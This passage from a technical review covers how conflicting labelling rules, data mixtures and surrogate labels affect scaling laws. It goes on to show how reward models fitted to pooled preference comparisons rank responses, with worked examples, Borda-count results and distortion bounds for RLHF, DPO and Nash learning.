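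In the main text, Jagadeesan and colleagues calculate each company's safety violation as if the company had unlimited data. An appendix drops this simplification. When the incumbent has unlimited data and the entrant is unconstrained, the threshold stays the same up to constants. For the other two cases, they prove only upper bounds on the entrant's data, and only for δ up to 1, which includes ν = 0.34. The bounds are loose. For an incumbent with a very large but finite dataset and a limit of 0.81Δ, the bound is about 560 million examples, 95 times the main-text figure. They expect that a better proof would close much of this gap.

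With unlimited data, training on the mixture can leave a model further from the safety rule than no training at all. A model that always outputs 0 has a safety violation equal to the variance of the safety labels. After training on unlimited data, the violation is 2α²(1−ρ) times that variance. At α = 0.9, this is 0.81 times the variance if ρ = 0.5, but 1.62 times if the two rules are unrelated (ρ = 0).

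Because the theorems require α to be at least 0.5, they don't cover companies that put safety first. The strictest limit they allow is 0.25Δ, or 0.56Δ for the excess loss, where Jagadeesan and colleagues raise the minimum α to 0.75 to simplify the algebra. They leave the wider range to future work.

They also allow only two rules, whereas a pool of annotators may hold many. Suppose the 10% of labels not from β1 came from a great many people, each with their own rule, and every pair of rules had the same correlation ρ. The differences between these people would partly cancel, so the floor would be half as high as with a single second rule. The overfitting error would hardly change, because labels that cancel on average still contradict one another in a finite sample.

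The missing bound on the gap between the actual loss and its deterministic equivalent affects all of these results. Jagadeesan and colleagues suspect that they could drop the bounded-weights requirement and some of the restrictions on the inputs by assuming a stronger, "local" form of the random-matrix law behind their formula, but they do not work this out.

### Networks that could represent both objectives

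Two different linear rules disagree on almost every input. Helpfulness and safety in a chatbot conflict on far fewer inputs, such as requests for dangerous information. A neural network can learn to refuse those requests and still answer questions about algebra. If the prompt determines which objective applies, a large enough network can learn both without any floor, as with code and news. Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge a case of this kind, in which safety means performing well for several groups and one predictor can do so perfectly for all of them. An incumbent with unlimited data then keeps all its users, no matter how closely regulators watch it.

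If nothing in the input tells the two kinds of label apart, the floor remains however flexible the model is. (Telling the model who gave each label changes the input, and with it the problem.)

There is less reason to expect the exponents to carry over to neural networks. They depend on ridge regression with a fixed set of directions, whereas a network learns its own features, and conflicting labels may affect which ones it learns. The regression model can't show how much data a network needs before it can distinguish the situations in which each objective applies, or whether it ever will. The evidence that Jagadeesan and colleagues cite for using regression as a stand-in for language models comes from training on a single objective, and they leave the comparison for several objectives to future work.

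## Mixed inputs, noisy labels and conflicting labelling rules compared

Random labelling errors slow learning, and scaling laws fitted to ordinary pretraining text, where labels don't conflict, include a loss floor that varies with the data mixture. A loss curve that slows down and then flattens therefore does not prove that the labels conflict. To tell the cases apart, one has to check which parts of the data scaling law change: the constant A, the exponent ν or the loss floor.

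### Different inputs, one labelling rule

In *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) study regression on two datasets that follow the same linear rule but contain different kinds of input. They ask whether the second dataset can improve the scaling exponent or only serves as extra examples. The datasets may also differ in size and in the variance of their label noise. The loss is the mean squared difference between the model's predictions and the rule's answers on new inputs from one dataset, the target. Because both datasets follow the same rule, the model can learn it from enough data from either one, so mixing them creates no floor on the loss.

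As before, the fit learns the strong directions first, and the directions it has not resolved add m^(−ν) to the loss, where ν is the exponent for labels without random errors. Each resolved direction also has a price, because random errors distort its weight. With N target examples and errors of variance 1, the price is 1/N per direction. Now add N₂ auxiliary examples whose inputs vary more in the target's weak directions, so that the ratio of auxiliary to target variance grows as i^g in direction i. They carry as much information about direction i as N₂ × i^g target examples would. The loss becomes

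loss ≈ m^(−ν) + sum over i up to m of 1/(N + N₂ × i^g)

Wu and colleagues prove that, with the best m, this is within a constant factor of the minimax loss, the lowest worst-case loss any method can guarantee for a given class of rules.

Without auxiliary data the sum is m/N, and the best choice of m gives an exponent of ν/(1+ν). If g is above 1, the terms shrink so fast that the sum stays bounded however large m gets, so the fit can keep resolving weaker directions while barely increasing the sum. Writing N₂ as N^t, Wu and colleagues show that the mixture has a better exponent than either dataset alone exactly when g is above 1 and t lies between 1 − g/(1+ν) and 1. If t is below this range, the auxiliary examples help only in directions that the target data already cover well, and if t is above it, the target examples no longer affect the exponent.

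In one simulation, the variances correspond to g = 2 and ν = 3.4, so t must be between 0.55 and 1. At t = 0.75, the exponent is 0.77 for the target data alone, 0.75 for the auxiliary data alone and 0.875 for both together. With a million target examples, t = 0.75 corresponds to about 32,000 auxiliary examples. If the hidden constants are 1, adding them cuts the loss to roughly a quarter of its value with target data alone. Ridge regression achieves the best possible exponent throughout this range of t, without the developer needing to know in advance how the inputs vary.

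The result does not cover exponents as small as those of language models, which are estimated at around 0.3. The setup requires ν to be larger than g, so when g is above 1, the target-only exponent ν/(1+ν) must be above one half. For g between 0 and 1, adding enough auxiliary data still improves on the target-only exponent, but the auxiliary data alone would do as well. For example, if the target-only exponent is 0.28, an equally large auxiliary dataset with g = 0.2 has an exponent of 0.33, and so does the mixture. A model can learn the target rule faster from auxiliary data than from target data because the weights on weak directions are easier to estimate from inputs that vary more along them.

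Wu and colleagues also trained a GPT-2-style language model with 81.5 million parameters from scratch. The target data were 4 to 21 million tokens from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, and the auxiliary data came from the six other domains of the public corpus SlimPajama. When the amount of auxiliary data grew in proportion to the amount of target data raised to the power 1.25, the test loss on StackExchange fell faster than with either source alone. They saw no such gain at powers of 0.75 and 1.75. Tokens that are rare in StackExchange were more frequent in the auxiliary text, which resembles the extra variance in weak directions.

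This is suggestive, but the theorem requires t to be below 1, and here it is 1.25. The target data also cover only a fivefold range, so the fitted slope depends heavily on the assumed floor. I would treat the experiment as evidence that the growth rate of the auxiliary data matters, not as a test of the formula.

*Model Performance Scaling with Multiple Data Sources* (Hashimoto, 2021) assumes that the mixture changes only the constant in the scaling law, not the exponent. Under that assumption, a few training runs are enough to fit a law for many mixtures. The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in loss on two standard supervised tasks and 83% on harder translation and question-answering tasks. *Performance Scaling via Optimal Transport* (2023) argues that a single exponent extrapolates poorly when sources differ in quality, for example in how noisy their labels are, and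 lets both the slope and the constant depend on the mixture.

### Fitted laws for pretraining mixtures

Developers of language models mostly want to know what proportions of web pages, code and books to train on. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, fitted two laws for the loss on a chosen target domain. Write h_i for the share of training tokens from domain i, P for the number of parameters and N for the number of tokens. The additive law is

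loss = E + 1/(sum over i of C_i × h_i^(c_i)) + A/P^a + B/N^b

where every letter other than h_i, P and N stands for a number to be fitted. The joint law has the same form, except that A and B also depend on the mixture:

A(h) = (sum over i of A_i × h_i)^p and B(h) = (sum over i of B_i × h_i)^q

In the additive law, the shares appear in only one term, which does not depend on model size P or the amount of data N, so the mixture that minimises that term is best for every P and N. In the joint law, the shares also appear in B(h)/N^b, which shrinks as N grows. If one mixture makes B(h) small and another makes the floor low, the first is better for a short training run and the second for a long one. A(h) creates the same trade-off between small and large models.

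Shukor and colleagues fitted both laws to language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and tested them on models with 3 and 7 billion. The average prediction error across seven text domains was 1.39% for the additive law and 1.30% for the joint law. The additive law was more accurate on five of the seven domains, and nearly all of the joint law's advantage came from Wikipedia, where it reduced the error from 4.45% to 2.09%. Multimodal models trained on the mixtures that each law recommended performed about equally well. So these results don't settle whether the best mixture changes much with scale.

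*AutoScale* (2024) provides further evidence that the best data mixture changes with scale. It finds the best mixtures at small scales, then extrapolates them to larger ones. For GPT-2 Large, this reduced validation perplexity (a standard transformation of the loss) 28% faster than the baselines. Any such change is a problem for developers who tune the mixture on a small proxy model and reuse it for the large one, a common shortcut that Chen and colleagues describe in their survey, because it assumes that the ranking of mixtures stays roughly the same.

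Shukor and colleagues also let the exponents a and b depend on the mixture and report no significant improvement. This fuller law reduced the average error from 1.30% to 1.21% for language models and from 2.21% to 2.04% for vision models, but raised it from 0.58% to 0.60% for multimodal models. If the exponents vary across these mixtures, they vary too little to matter for prediction.

The floor in these laws, the loss that remains even with unlimited parameters and data, is harder to interpret. In the additive law it includes the second term, which Shukor and colleagues explain as the distance between the target domain's text and the output of an unlimited model that has learned the mixture perfectly. That distance should be small, because such a model could almost always infer the domain from context. An ideal model of the mixture gives any document from domain i at least h_i times the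 probability that an ideal model of that domain alone would give it, so its total loss on the document is higher by at most ln(1/h_i). For a domain with a 10% share, that is 2.3 for the whole document, or 0.0023 per token in a 1,000-token document. If changing the mixture moves a fitted floor by much more than this, the fitted floor must include some loss that more data or a larger model would eventually remove.

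The theory of Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, has no mixture-dependent floor. They assume that domains share common skills, such as basic grammar, and that each domain also has its own rare skills. A model with P parameters has room for a limited number of skills, and it learns those that reduce the training loss most. More code in the mixture makes rare coding skills more valuable, and they displace rare skills from other domains. Dai and Zheng call this capacity competition. A second effect, noise reduction, comes from the number of times the model has seen each skill. Together, these give the loss on domain i as

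loss on domain i ≈ c_i × x_i^(−b_i) + A_i × (N × h_i)^(−a_i) + E_i

where x_i measures how far the model gets through the skills of domain i, and depends on P and on all the shares. The floor E_i is the same for every mixture. In the middle term, the share acts only on the constant: halving a domain's share has the same effect as halving the total number of tokens. With an exponent of 0.28, that raises the term by 21%.

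If capacity competition were the only effect, the best training mixture would match the evaluation mixture. The middle term shifts the best mixture towards domains that are harder to learn. This term shrinks as N grows, so under this theory the best mixture changes with scale.

Dai and Zheng tested their formula on 64 models with a billion parameters each, all trained on different mixtures of 17 domains. Its average error on held-out mixtures was 1.5%, compared with 2.2% for the additive law, and it needed 85 fitted numbers instead of 595. Because all 64 models had the same size and number of training tokens, this comparison cannot distinguish a floor from a slowly falling term. In a second test, which is more informative about scale, they fitted the formula to models with 122 million parameters and used it to choose a mixture for a model with 1 billion. The resulting loss matched the loss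 from a mixture chosen with the additive law, which Shukor and colleagues had fitted with data from models of about the target size.

The theory assumes a single labelling rule for all domains, so it does not cover people who want different answers to the same prompt.

### When substitute labels help

A developer who has few labels of the right kind may add cheaper ones from elsewhere. In *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu allow the cheaper source to follow a different labelling rule. Their setup records each example's source, unlike an annotation file that mixes everyone's answers, so the developer can weight the two sources differently.

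The one-number example shows how much this matters. Suppose that there are R real labels and S surrogate labels, that the true answers of the two sources differ by d, and that every label has random noise with variance 1. Pooling all the labels gives an expected squared error of

(S/(R+S))² × d² + 1/(R+S)

As S grows, the second part vanishes but the first rises to d², the error from using surrogate labels alone. The alternative is to average each source separately and then combine the averages, with a weight w on the surrogate average and 1 − w on the real one. Choosing the best w and rearranging the resulting formula gives

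expected squared error = 1/(R + 1/(d² + 1/S))

The surrogate labels are therefore equivalent to 1/(d² + 1/S) extra real labels, and never more than 1/d². The table shows the errors for 100 real labels and d = 0.1.

| Surrogate labels | Error when pooled | Error with the best weight | Real labels that the surrogates replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.0075 | 0.0067 | 50 |
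| 1,000 | 0.0092 | 0.0052 | 91 |
| Unlimited | 0.0100 | 0.0050 | 100 |

Pooling helps at first but eventually loses all of its gains. With the best weight, each additional surrogate label still helps, but less than the one before. If d is 1, as it was for the minority in the original example, even unlimited surrogate labels are worth only one real label. Surrogate labels are therefore useful when the gap between the two sources is small compared with the uncertainty that the real labels leave. As real labels accumulate, that uncertainty falls and the best weight on the surrogates approaches zero, which removes the floor.

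For models with more than one number to estimate, Jain and colleagues propose the scaling law

excess error ≈ w² × F + [w² × s^(1/ν) + (1−w)² × r^(1/ν)]^ν

Here F, s and r are all errors on the real task. F is the error that remains after training on unlimited surrogate data, s is the reducible part of the error from surrogate data alone, and r is the error from real data alone. If r falls as R^(−ν), then r^(1/ν) falls as 1/R. The law converts s and r into the form they have in the one-number example, combines them and converts the result back. A developer can estimate F, s and r from separate training runs on each source and then calculate the best weight, or choose the weight using a validation set of real examples.

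They tested the law on several pairs of datasets. One experiment classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, using Rotten Tomatoes reviews as the surrogate data. Another predicted how long cancer patients would live without their disease progressing, using female patients as the real data and male patients as the surrogate. The law predicted the test error well as the weight changed. On the film reviews, adding surrogate data could make the unweighted fit worse, while the fit with the best weight kept improving. People on IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes probably agree about what makes a review positive, so this experiment tests mixed inputs more than conflicting rules.

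A simulation with ridge regression is a cleaner test because the two rules really differ there. With 500 weights and 1,000 real examples, surrogate data reduced the error even when the two rules were unrelated (ρ = 0). Jain and colleagues attribute this to Stein's paradox. When estimating three or more numbers from noisy data, pulling the estimates slightly towards any fixed point can lower the expected total error, and here the surrogate data supply that point.

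This doesn't mean that an unrelated objective contains useful information. The simulation used a penalty on large weights that was close to zero. By a standard formula, the expected error without surrogate data is then about 1.0, no better than always answering 0. A well-chosen penalty alone would reduce it to about 0.41. The penalty pulls the weights towards zero. If the two rules have equally large weights and ρ is below 0.5, zero is closer to the primary rule than the second rule is.

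According to Jagadeesan and colleagues, Song and colleagues (2024) study a similar problem, and their high-dimensional regression results, like those of Jain and colleagues, assume that inputs vary equally in all directions. This leaves no progressively weaker directions to discover. Once the examples far outnumber the weights, the error above the floor falls as 1/N, as in the one-number example, without the slowdown that Jagadeesan and colleagues found. That slowdown requires both conflicting labels and an endless series of progressively weaker directions.

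### How far a second objective behaves like noise

In regression with two rules, the exponent fell from ν to ν/(1+ν) once overfitting to the second rule's labels began to matter. Wu and colleagues report the same exponent for a single dataset with one rule and random errors. The exponents match because the disagreement between the two rules acts on the fit like random error with variance α(1−α)Δ. At α = 0.9 and ρ = 0.5, this variance is 9% of the variance of the primary labels.

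A drop in the exponent is therefore evidence of a second objective only if the labels are otherwise nearly free of error. If they already contain random errors of the same size as the disagreement, the exponent has already dropped, and the second objective only doubles the noise. At ν = 0.34, doubling the noise raises the part of the loss above the floor by about 19% and leaves the exponent at 0.25. Human labels contain many errors, so a developer may miss a real conflict when looking for it in the slope of a scaling plot.

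The same reasoning may explain part of the dispute about whether sources share an exponent. Once noise limits learning from both sources, more noise changes only the constant. But cleaner labels reach that stage later, at around σ^(−2/ν) examples if the label errors have variance σ². Over a limited range of N, a model trained on a clean source can therefore still be improving with exponent ν while one trained on a noisy source has already slowed down.

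Unlike random errors that average out to zero, a second objective also shifts the average label, and this shift creates the floor. Suppose that a developer collects a hundred labels for every input and averages them. The random errors shrink to a hundredth of their variance, and so does the noise-like part of the disagreement. The floor does not move at all. (Random errors do produce a floor if the developer measures the loss on noisy held-out labels, but that floor is the same for every model.)

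Minimising the absolute gap to the labels instead of the squared gap can help, because the fit then estimates the median label rather than the average. When more than half of the labels follow the primary rule and none contain random errors, the median is the primary answer, so the floor vanishes with unlimited data, even without a record of who gave which label. Random errors blur the two answers together and bring most of the floor back. In the one-number example, where the noise has variance 1 and the two answers differ by 1, the median is 0.91, hardly closer to the true answer of 1 than the average of 0.90.

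The table compares the kinds of mixing. Loss here means the gap to the primary objective's true answers or, for pretraining text, the prediction loss on the target domain.

| Kind of mixing | Constant | Exponent | Floor | What would remove the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different inputs, one rule | Changes | Can improve if the added inputs vary more in the target's weak directions | None from mixing | Not needed |
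| Pretraining domains that the context identifies | Changes | Little or no change in fitted laws | Depends on the mixture in some fitted laws, but nearly constant in principle | More data and a larger model, for the part due to slow learning or limited size |
| Random errors that average out to zero | Rises with the noise | Falls from ν to ν/(1+ν) when noise first matters, then stays there | None | Not needed |
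| Surrogate labels from a known source with a different rule | Depends on the weight | Unchanged in the proposed law | w²F at a fixed weight w | Lowering the weight as real labels accumulate |
| Two rules that the input does not tell apart | Rises with the disagreement | Falls from ν to ν/(1+ν) if the labels are otherwise clean | (1−α)²Δ | A record of which rule produced each label |

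## What a reward model learns from unlimited pooled comparisons

With a squared loss and unlimited data, a model trained on pooled labels learns the weighted average of the labelling rules. Reward models instead learn from choices between two responses. Pooling these choices can lead a model to prefer the response that is worse on average, even with unlimited data.

### One pair of responses

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer response A to response B by 2 units of reward, and the other 40% prefer B by 4. Everyone chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, so people in the majority pick A with probability 0.881 and people in the minority pick it with probability 0.018. Nobody records which group each label came from.

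On average B is better by 0.4, because 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4. But the share of comparisons that A wins is

0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.018 = 0.536

A pooled reward model matches this share exactly if it scores A higher than B by ln(0.536/0.464), or 0.14, and with unlimited data it converges to that gap. More data only makes it more certain that A ranks above B. By chance, B wins the majority in about one in five samples of 100 comparisons and about one in a hundred samples of 1,000.

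A choice shows which response someone prefers but little about how strongly, because the logistic curve is nearly flat at large reward differences. If the minority preferred B by 400 units instead of 4, A would still win 52.8% of comparisons, even though B's average reward would be about 159 units higher.

A population in which everyone prefers A by 0.14 would produce the same data. In that population, A really is better on average, so no training method that sees only these anonymous choices can be right about both populations. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that this problem arises whenever the curve linking reward differences to choice probabilities is not a straight line.

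### What a flat loss curve can mean

Measured in nats (the unit of the loss when its logarithm is natural), the loss floors for this pair are:

| Model | Loss floor (nats) | Choices it predicts correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.693 | 50% |
| Pooled reward model | 0.691 | 53.6% |
| Reward model that knows the annotator's group | 0.255 | 92.1% |

The pooled model's loss is within about 0.005 of its floor after only 100 comparisons, and the curve is flat from then on. The curve would also level off at 0.69 if everyone preferred A by 0.14. In that case, people would hardly care which response they got, and no information about the annotators could lower the loss. In the mixed population, knowing each annotator's group removes 63% of the loss. A flat curve, including one in large-scale training, can therefore mean either that people hardly care or that the model lacks information about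 the annotators, rather than data.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. It includes anything that affects the labels but is not part of the model's input, such as the annotator's identity or objective. They propose detecting it by training a model that gives each response a range of possible rewards instead of one score. On a dataset in which some labels were about helpfulness and others about harmlessness, they estimated that the responses explained 0.89 of the variation in reward for the helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for both together.

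This method would not work on a single pair, because a small average difference with little spread can give the same win rate as a large difference with a lot of spread. It has to infer the spread from the win rates of many responses together, and it assumes a shape for the distribution of rewards.

### With more responses, the fit follows Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks any number of responses by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each response by its average chance of beating the others. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally likely to appear. It also assumes that the model can assign any score to each response, with a penalty on large scores that guarantees a unique solution.

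Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that does not need all pairs to be equally common. At the best fit, no small change to the score r(y) of a response y can lower the loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives

average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over opponents z = average of P(y preferred to z) over opponents z

where σ is the logistic function. The right-hand side is the Borda count of y. The left-hand side is the win rate that the model predicts for y, which rises with r(y). Since every response faces the same pool of opponents, a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

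With two responses, Borda count simply picks the one that wins most comparisons. With more, the ranking can depend on which responses annotators happen to see. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with two equally large groups:

| Response | First group's reward | Second group's reward | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
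| X | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Y | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Y has the highest average reward, and it narrowly beats X in direct comparisons. But X beats Z 57% of the time, while Y beats Z only 52% of the time. If 2% of the responses in the pool are Z and the rest are split evenly between X and Y, the pooled fit ranks Y first, but at 4% it ranks X first. People's preferences are the same in both cases, and more data would not change either ranking.

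Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for three political groups from answers to 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Changing how often each answer option appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 of the questions and the top answer for 136. These figures depend on the choice model they used to turn survey answers into rewards.

A wrong ranking need not have a large effect. In another of their examples, one group strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. The pooled fit ranks medium summaries first, although they have the lowest average reward. But they win only 50.3% of their comparisons, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.013. An assistant trained with a substantial penalty for moving away from its starting model would barely change its behaviour in response, though if the penalty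 is weak, optimisation can turn even a small difference into a large shift.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled fitting ranks responses by average reward if people's deviations from the average are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for each, under a mild condition on that distribution. For any pair of responses, the differences in reward are then symmetric around their average. The result doesn't apply to the 60/40 population, where the differences are asymmetric because the majority's preference is weak and the minority's is strong.

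The Borda theorem describes an ideal fit, but a real reward model scores all responses with one set of parameters, so changing one score changes others. According to Halpern and colleagues, earlier work proved that a reward model that is linear in fixed features can rank a response below one that every annotator likes less.

### Why aim for average reward?

Adding 10 to all of the minority's rewards would not change any of their choices, and Shirali and colleagues argue that it should not change the target of training either. In the 60/40 example, set the reward of B to 0 for both groups. A is then worth 2 to the majority and −4 to the minority, so a developer who wants to protect the worse-off group picks B. After adding 10 to the minority's rewards, A is worth 2 to the majority and 6 to the minority, while B is worth 0 and 10. The same developer now picks A, because its lowest reward is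 2 and B's is 0. The average favours B by 0.4 in both cases. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak technical conditions, only weighted sums of the groups' rewards rank the options the same way after such a shift. The average is the weighted sum that counts everyone equally.

This argument allows each group's rewards to have a different zero point, but it assumes that a unit of reward is worth the same in each group. In the Bradley–Terry model, the minority's 4-unit preference for B means only that they choose it 98% of the time. That could be because they care a great deal or just because they annotate more carefully. If a unit of the minority's reward is worth less than three-quarters of a unit of the majority's, A is better on average. The annotators' choices can't show whether this is the case, no matter how many are collected.

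Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, trace this requirement to Arrow's impossibility theorem, the result that no voting procedure satisfies a short list of basic efficiency and fairness conditions. Economists showed in the 1970s that the theorem depends on assuming that people's utilities can't be compared, and that averaging becomes an option once some comparison is possible.

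Average reward is a disputable target even if the units are comparable. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but many people would prefer the first. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving full weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Someone who thinks each person should count once, however strongly they feel, would say the pooled model is right to favour A, since 60% of people prefer it. Borda count tends to favour widely acceptable responses, and its critics say this rewards blandness. Shirali and colleagues describe the choice of target as a social and policy question.

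### What information about annotators makes possible

Shirali and colleagues prove that, under any continuous preference model, anonymous choices are not enough for a developer who does want average reward. They then ask how much annotator information would help direct methods such as DPO.

Knowing which pairs of labels came from the same person makes it possible to measure how much people's preferences differ. In the 60/40 population, someone who compares A and B on two independent occasions picks A both times with probability 0.466. If everyone had the same preferences, that probability would be 0.536², or 0.287. Shirali and colleagues use the gap between these probabilities to estimate the variance of people's reward differences and add a correction to the DPO loss.

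The correction is an approximation that works best when disagreement is mild. For the 60/40 pair, a fit that starts from equal rewards would still move towards A with the correction at its theoretical strength, and would move towards B only above about 1.4 times that strength. This is consistent with the paper's simulations, in which corrections above the theoretical strength worked better.

Now suppose that one person from every group labels every comparison. Shirali and colleagues found a loss that is consistent, meaning that minimising it with unlimited data gives the policy with the highest average reward, but it uses only the comparisons on which all the groups agree. It works because, among unanimous comparisons, the odds of A over B are e raised to the sum of the groups' reward differences. If five equal groups represent the 60/40 population, three prefer A by 2 and two prefer B by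 4. The sum is 3 × 2 − 2 × 4 = −2, and dividing by five gives the correct average of −0.4.

This loss discards almost all the comparisons, because all five groups agree on only about one in 540. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three groups, a direct method can converge to the right policy only if its loss ignores every comparison on which the groups disagree.

The theorem applies to losses that depend on the responses only through the probabilities that the trained model and the starting model give them. The discarded labels still contain useful information. To use every label, a developer can train a reward model for each group, average the models' scores, relabel the comparisons with the averages and then run DPO. This requires enough comparisons from each group to train its reward model.

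Shirali and colleagues tested their consistent loss on the language model Llama-3-8B, using three simulated groups that preferred long, short or medium-length text. The model's ranking of response pairs agreed with average reward in 67.4% of test cases when it was trained with ordinary DPO, and in 71.7% when it was trained with the consistent loss. To build the training data, they redrew the simulated labels for each pair until all three groups agreed, so the test shows the benefit of consistency but doesn't measure how many labels are needed to achieve it.

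Echenique and colleagues propose recording how long each choice takes. In their model, evidence for one response or the other builds up until it reaches a threshold and the annotator chooses, so stronger preferences lead to faster decisions. For the 60/40 pair, the model predicts that the minority would decide in about 63% of the time the majority takes. Echenique and colleagues can estimate the average reward difference from the choices and times together, even if every annotator is anonymous and makes only one choice.

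Inferring the strength of preferences from response times works only if all annotators share the same threshold. Otherwise, a cautious person with a strong preference looks nearly indifferent, because both kinds of people answer slowly. Assuming a shared threshold amounts to assuming a common unit of reward, so response times do not settle the dispute about comparing rewards between people. Echenique and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data and on choices between smaller payments soon and larger ones later, where estimates from choices alone levelled off at a wrong value. Standard preference datasets for language models do not include response times.

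### How much average utility can pooling lose?

If annotators stay anonymous and only their choices are available, some loss of average utility is unavoidable. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures this loss by distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a training method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means that users might get only half the achievable average utility. The paper assumes that each person's utility for a response lies between 0 and 1, and that the reward in the Bradley–Terry model is β times that utility, with the same β for everyone. The higher β is, the more reliably people choose the response they value more.

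The 60/40 example fits this framework with β = 4 if the majority values A at 0.5 and B at 0, and the minority values A at 0 and B at 1. The average utility is then 0.3 for A and 0.4 for B. Pooled training without a penalty picks A, so the ratio is 0.4/0.3, or about 1.33.

Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

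when there are many possible responses. In their worst case, a small minority values one special response at 1 and all others at 0. The majority gives every other response a tiny utility and the special one none. At β = 5, with a tiny utility of 0.01, a minority of about 2.5% makes every response win exactly half of its comparisons. The special response then has 2.5 times the average utility of any other, but nothing in the data shows which one it is.

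The bound rises with β, so more reliable choices can lead to larger losses. When β is small, the logistic curve is almost straight over the range of possible utilities, so win rates closely track average utility. When β is large, choices show which option someone prefers but almost nothing about how strongly they prefer it.

For pooled reward models without a penalty, Gölz and colleagues showed that the distortion is at most the square of this bound, and at least about β when β is large. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) lowered the upper limit for Borda count to twice the bound, which is less than the square when β exceeds about 3.8. Its proof applies to voters who rank all the options. The table uses the lower of the two upper limits.

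| β | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion that any method can guarantee | Upper limit for Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 10.0 |

Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible distortion. It replaces scores with a probability distribution over responses that wins at least half the time, on average, against any other distribution. With only two responses, it always gives the one that wins more comparisons, so it also picks A in the 60/40 example. It has an advantage over Borda count only when there are three or more responses.

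The difference between the methods is much larger when a penalty keeps the assistant close to its starting model. Nash learning keeps the same bound, measured against the best policy that is equally close to the starting model, but the distortion of standard RLHF and DPO can grow exponentially with β. In Gölz and colleagues' example, annotators mostly see a response that the starting model almost never gives. The scores of two other responses then depend mainly on how often each beats this one, which is weak evidence of which is better. The penalty forces the assistant to choose between those two, and the assistant picks the one with far lower average utility. The example works only if annotators see a very different mix of responses from the one the starting model produces. If the two mixes are the same, the largest distortion Gölz and colleagues can demonstrate is about β.

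All these bounds compare methods that treat every user alike. In the 60/40 example, an assistant given each user's group can give A to the majority and B to the minority, which raises the average utility to 0.7, from 0.4 for the best single response. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to assistants that are given each user's groups, both in training and in use. With enough data, the method meets the bound of Gölz and colleagues for every group at once, even if the groups overlap. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite response and the penalty allows the assistant to give it, the distortion for that group approaches 1. If group membership does not predict preferences, the bound does not improve.

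Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using the ratings to simulate one comparison per person. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with Nash learning without group information.

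## How many comparisons it takes to learn several preferences

When a user's group is known, an assistant can give the responses that group prefers, but someone first has to collect enough comparisons to learn those preferences. The number needed depends on how many groups there are and how much their preferences have in common.

In this section, K is the number of groups and d is the number of weights in a reward model, though both letters had other meanings in the regression results. Liu and colleagues explain in their survey that when a reward is a weighted sum of features from a language model, fitting it amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between two responses' features. The number of weights d is then the number of features, which ranges from 768 in the smallest GPT-2 to 12,288 in GPT-3. As a rule of thumb, learning d weights to within an error of ε takes about d/ε²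 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

### One model, K models or a compromise

If d is 1,000, K is 50 and ε is 0.05, training a separate model for each group takes 400,000 comparisons per group, or 20 million in all. A pooled model takes 400,000 in total, but it learns the pooled preference, which may suit some groups badly.

Multi-distribution learning lies between these extremes. It trains one predictor and judges it by its loss on the group where that loss is highest. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2022), in *On-Demand Sampling*, showed that the number of samples needed then grows with the sum of d and K rather than their product. The learner needs about (d + K)/ε² samples, or 420,000 in the example.

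The numbers of examples needed for fitting and checking add because checking a model takes far fewer examples than fitting one. Estimating a fixed model's average loss on one group to within ε takes about 1/ε² examples, however many parameters the model has. Checking all 50 groups therefore takes about 20,000 examples, on top of the 400,000 for fitting. The algorithm works like a repeated game in which a learner updates the model while an opponent shifts weight towards the groups with the highest losses. The next examples come mostly from those groups.

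| Approach | Comparisons, roughly | What each group gets |
|---|---|---|
| One pooled model | 400,000 | The pooled preference |
| One model that protects the worst-served group | 420,000 | The best shared compromise by that standard |
| 50 separate models | 20 million | A model of its own |

The extra 19.6 million comparisons can reduce error. In the one-number example, multi-distribution learning would draw half its labels from each group and arrive at 0.5, the best single answer for the worst-served group, whereas two separate models would bring both groups' errors towards zero.

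The number of comparisons also depends on how finely a developer divides people. PRISM contains feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. With the same d and ε, a separate model for each country would take 30 million comparisons in total, and a separate model for each person would take 600 million. The additive formula gives 430,000 for countries and 1 million for individuals.

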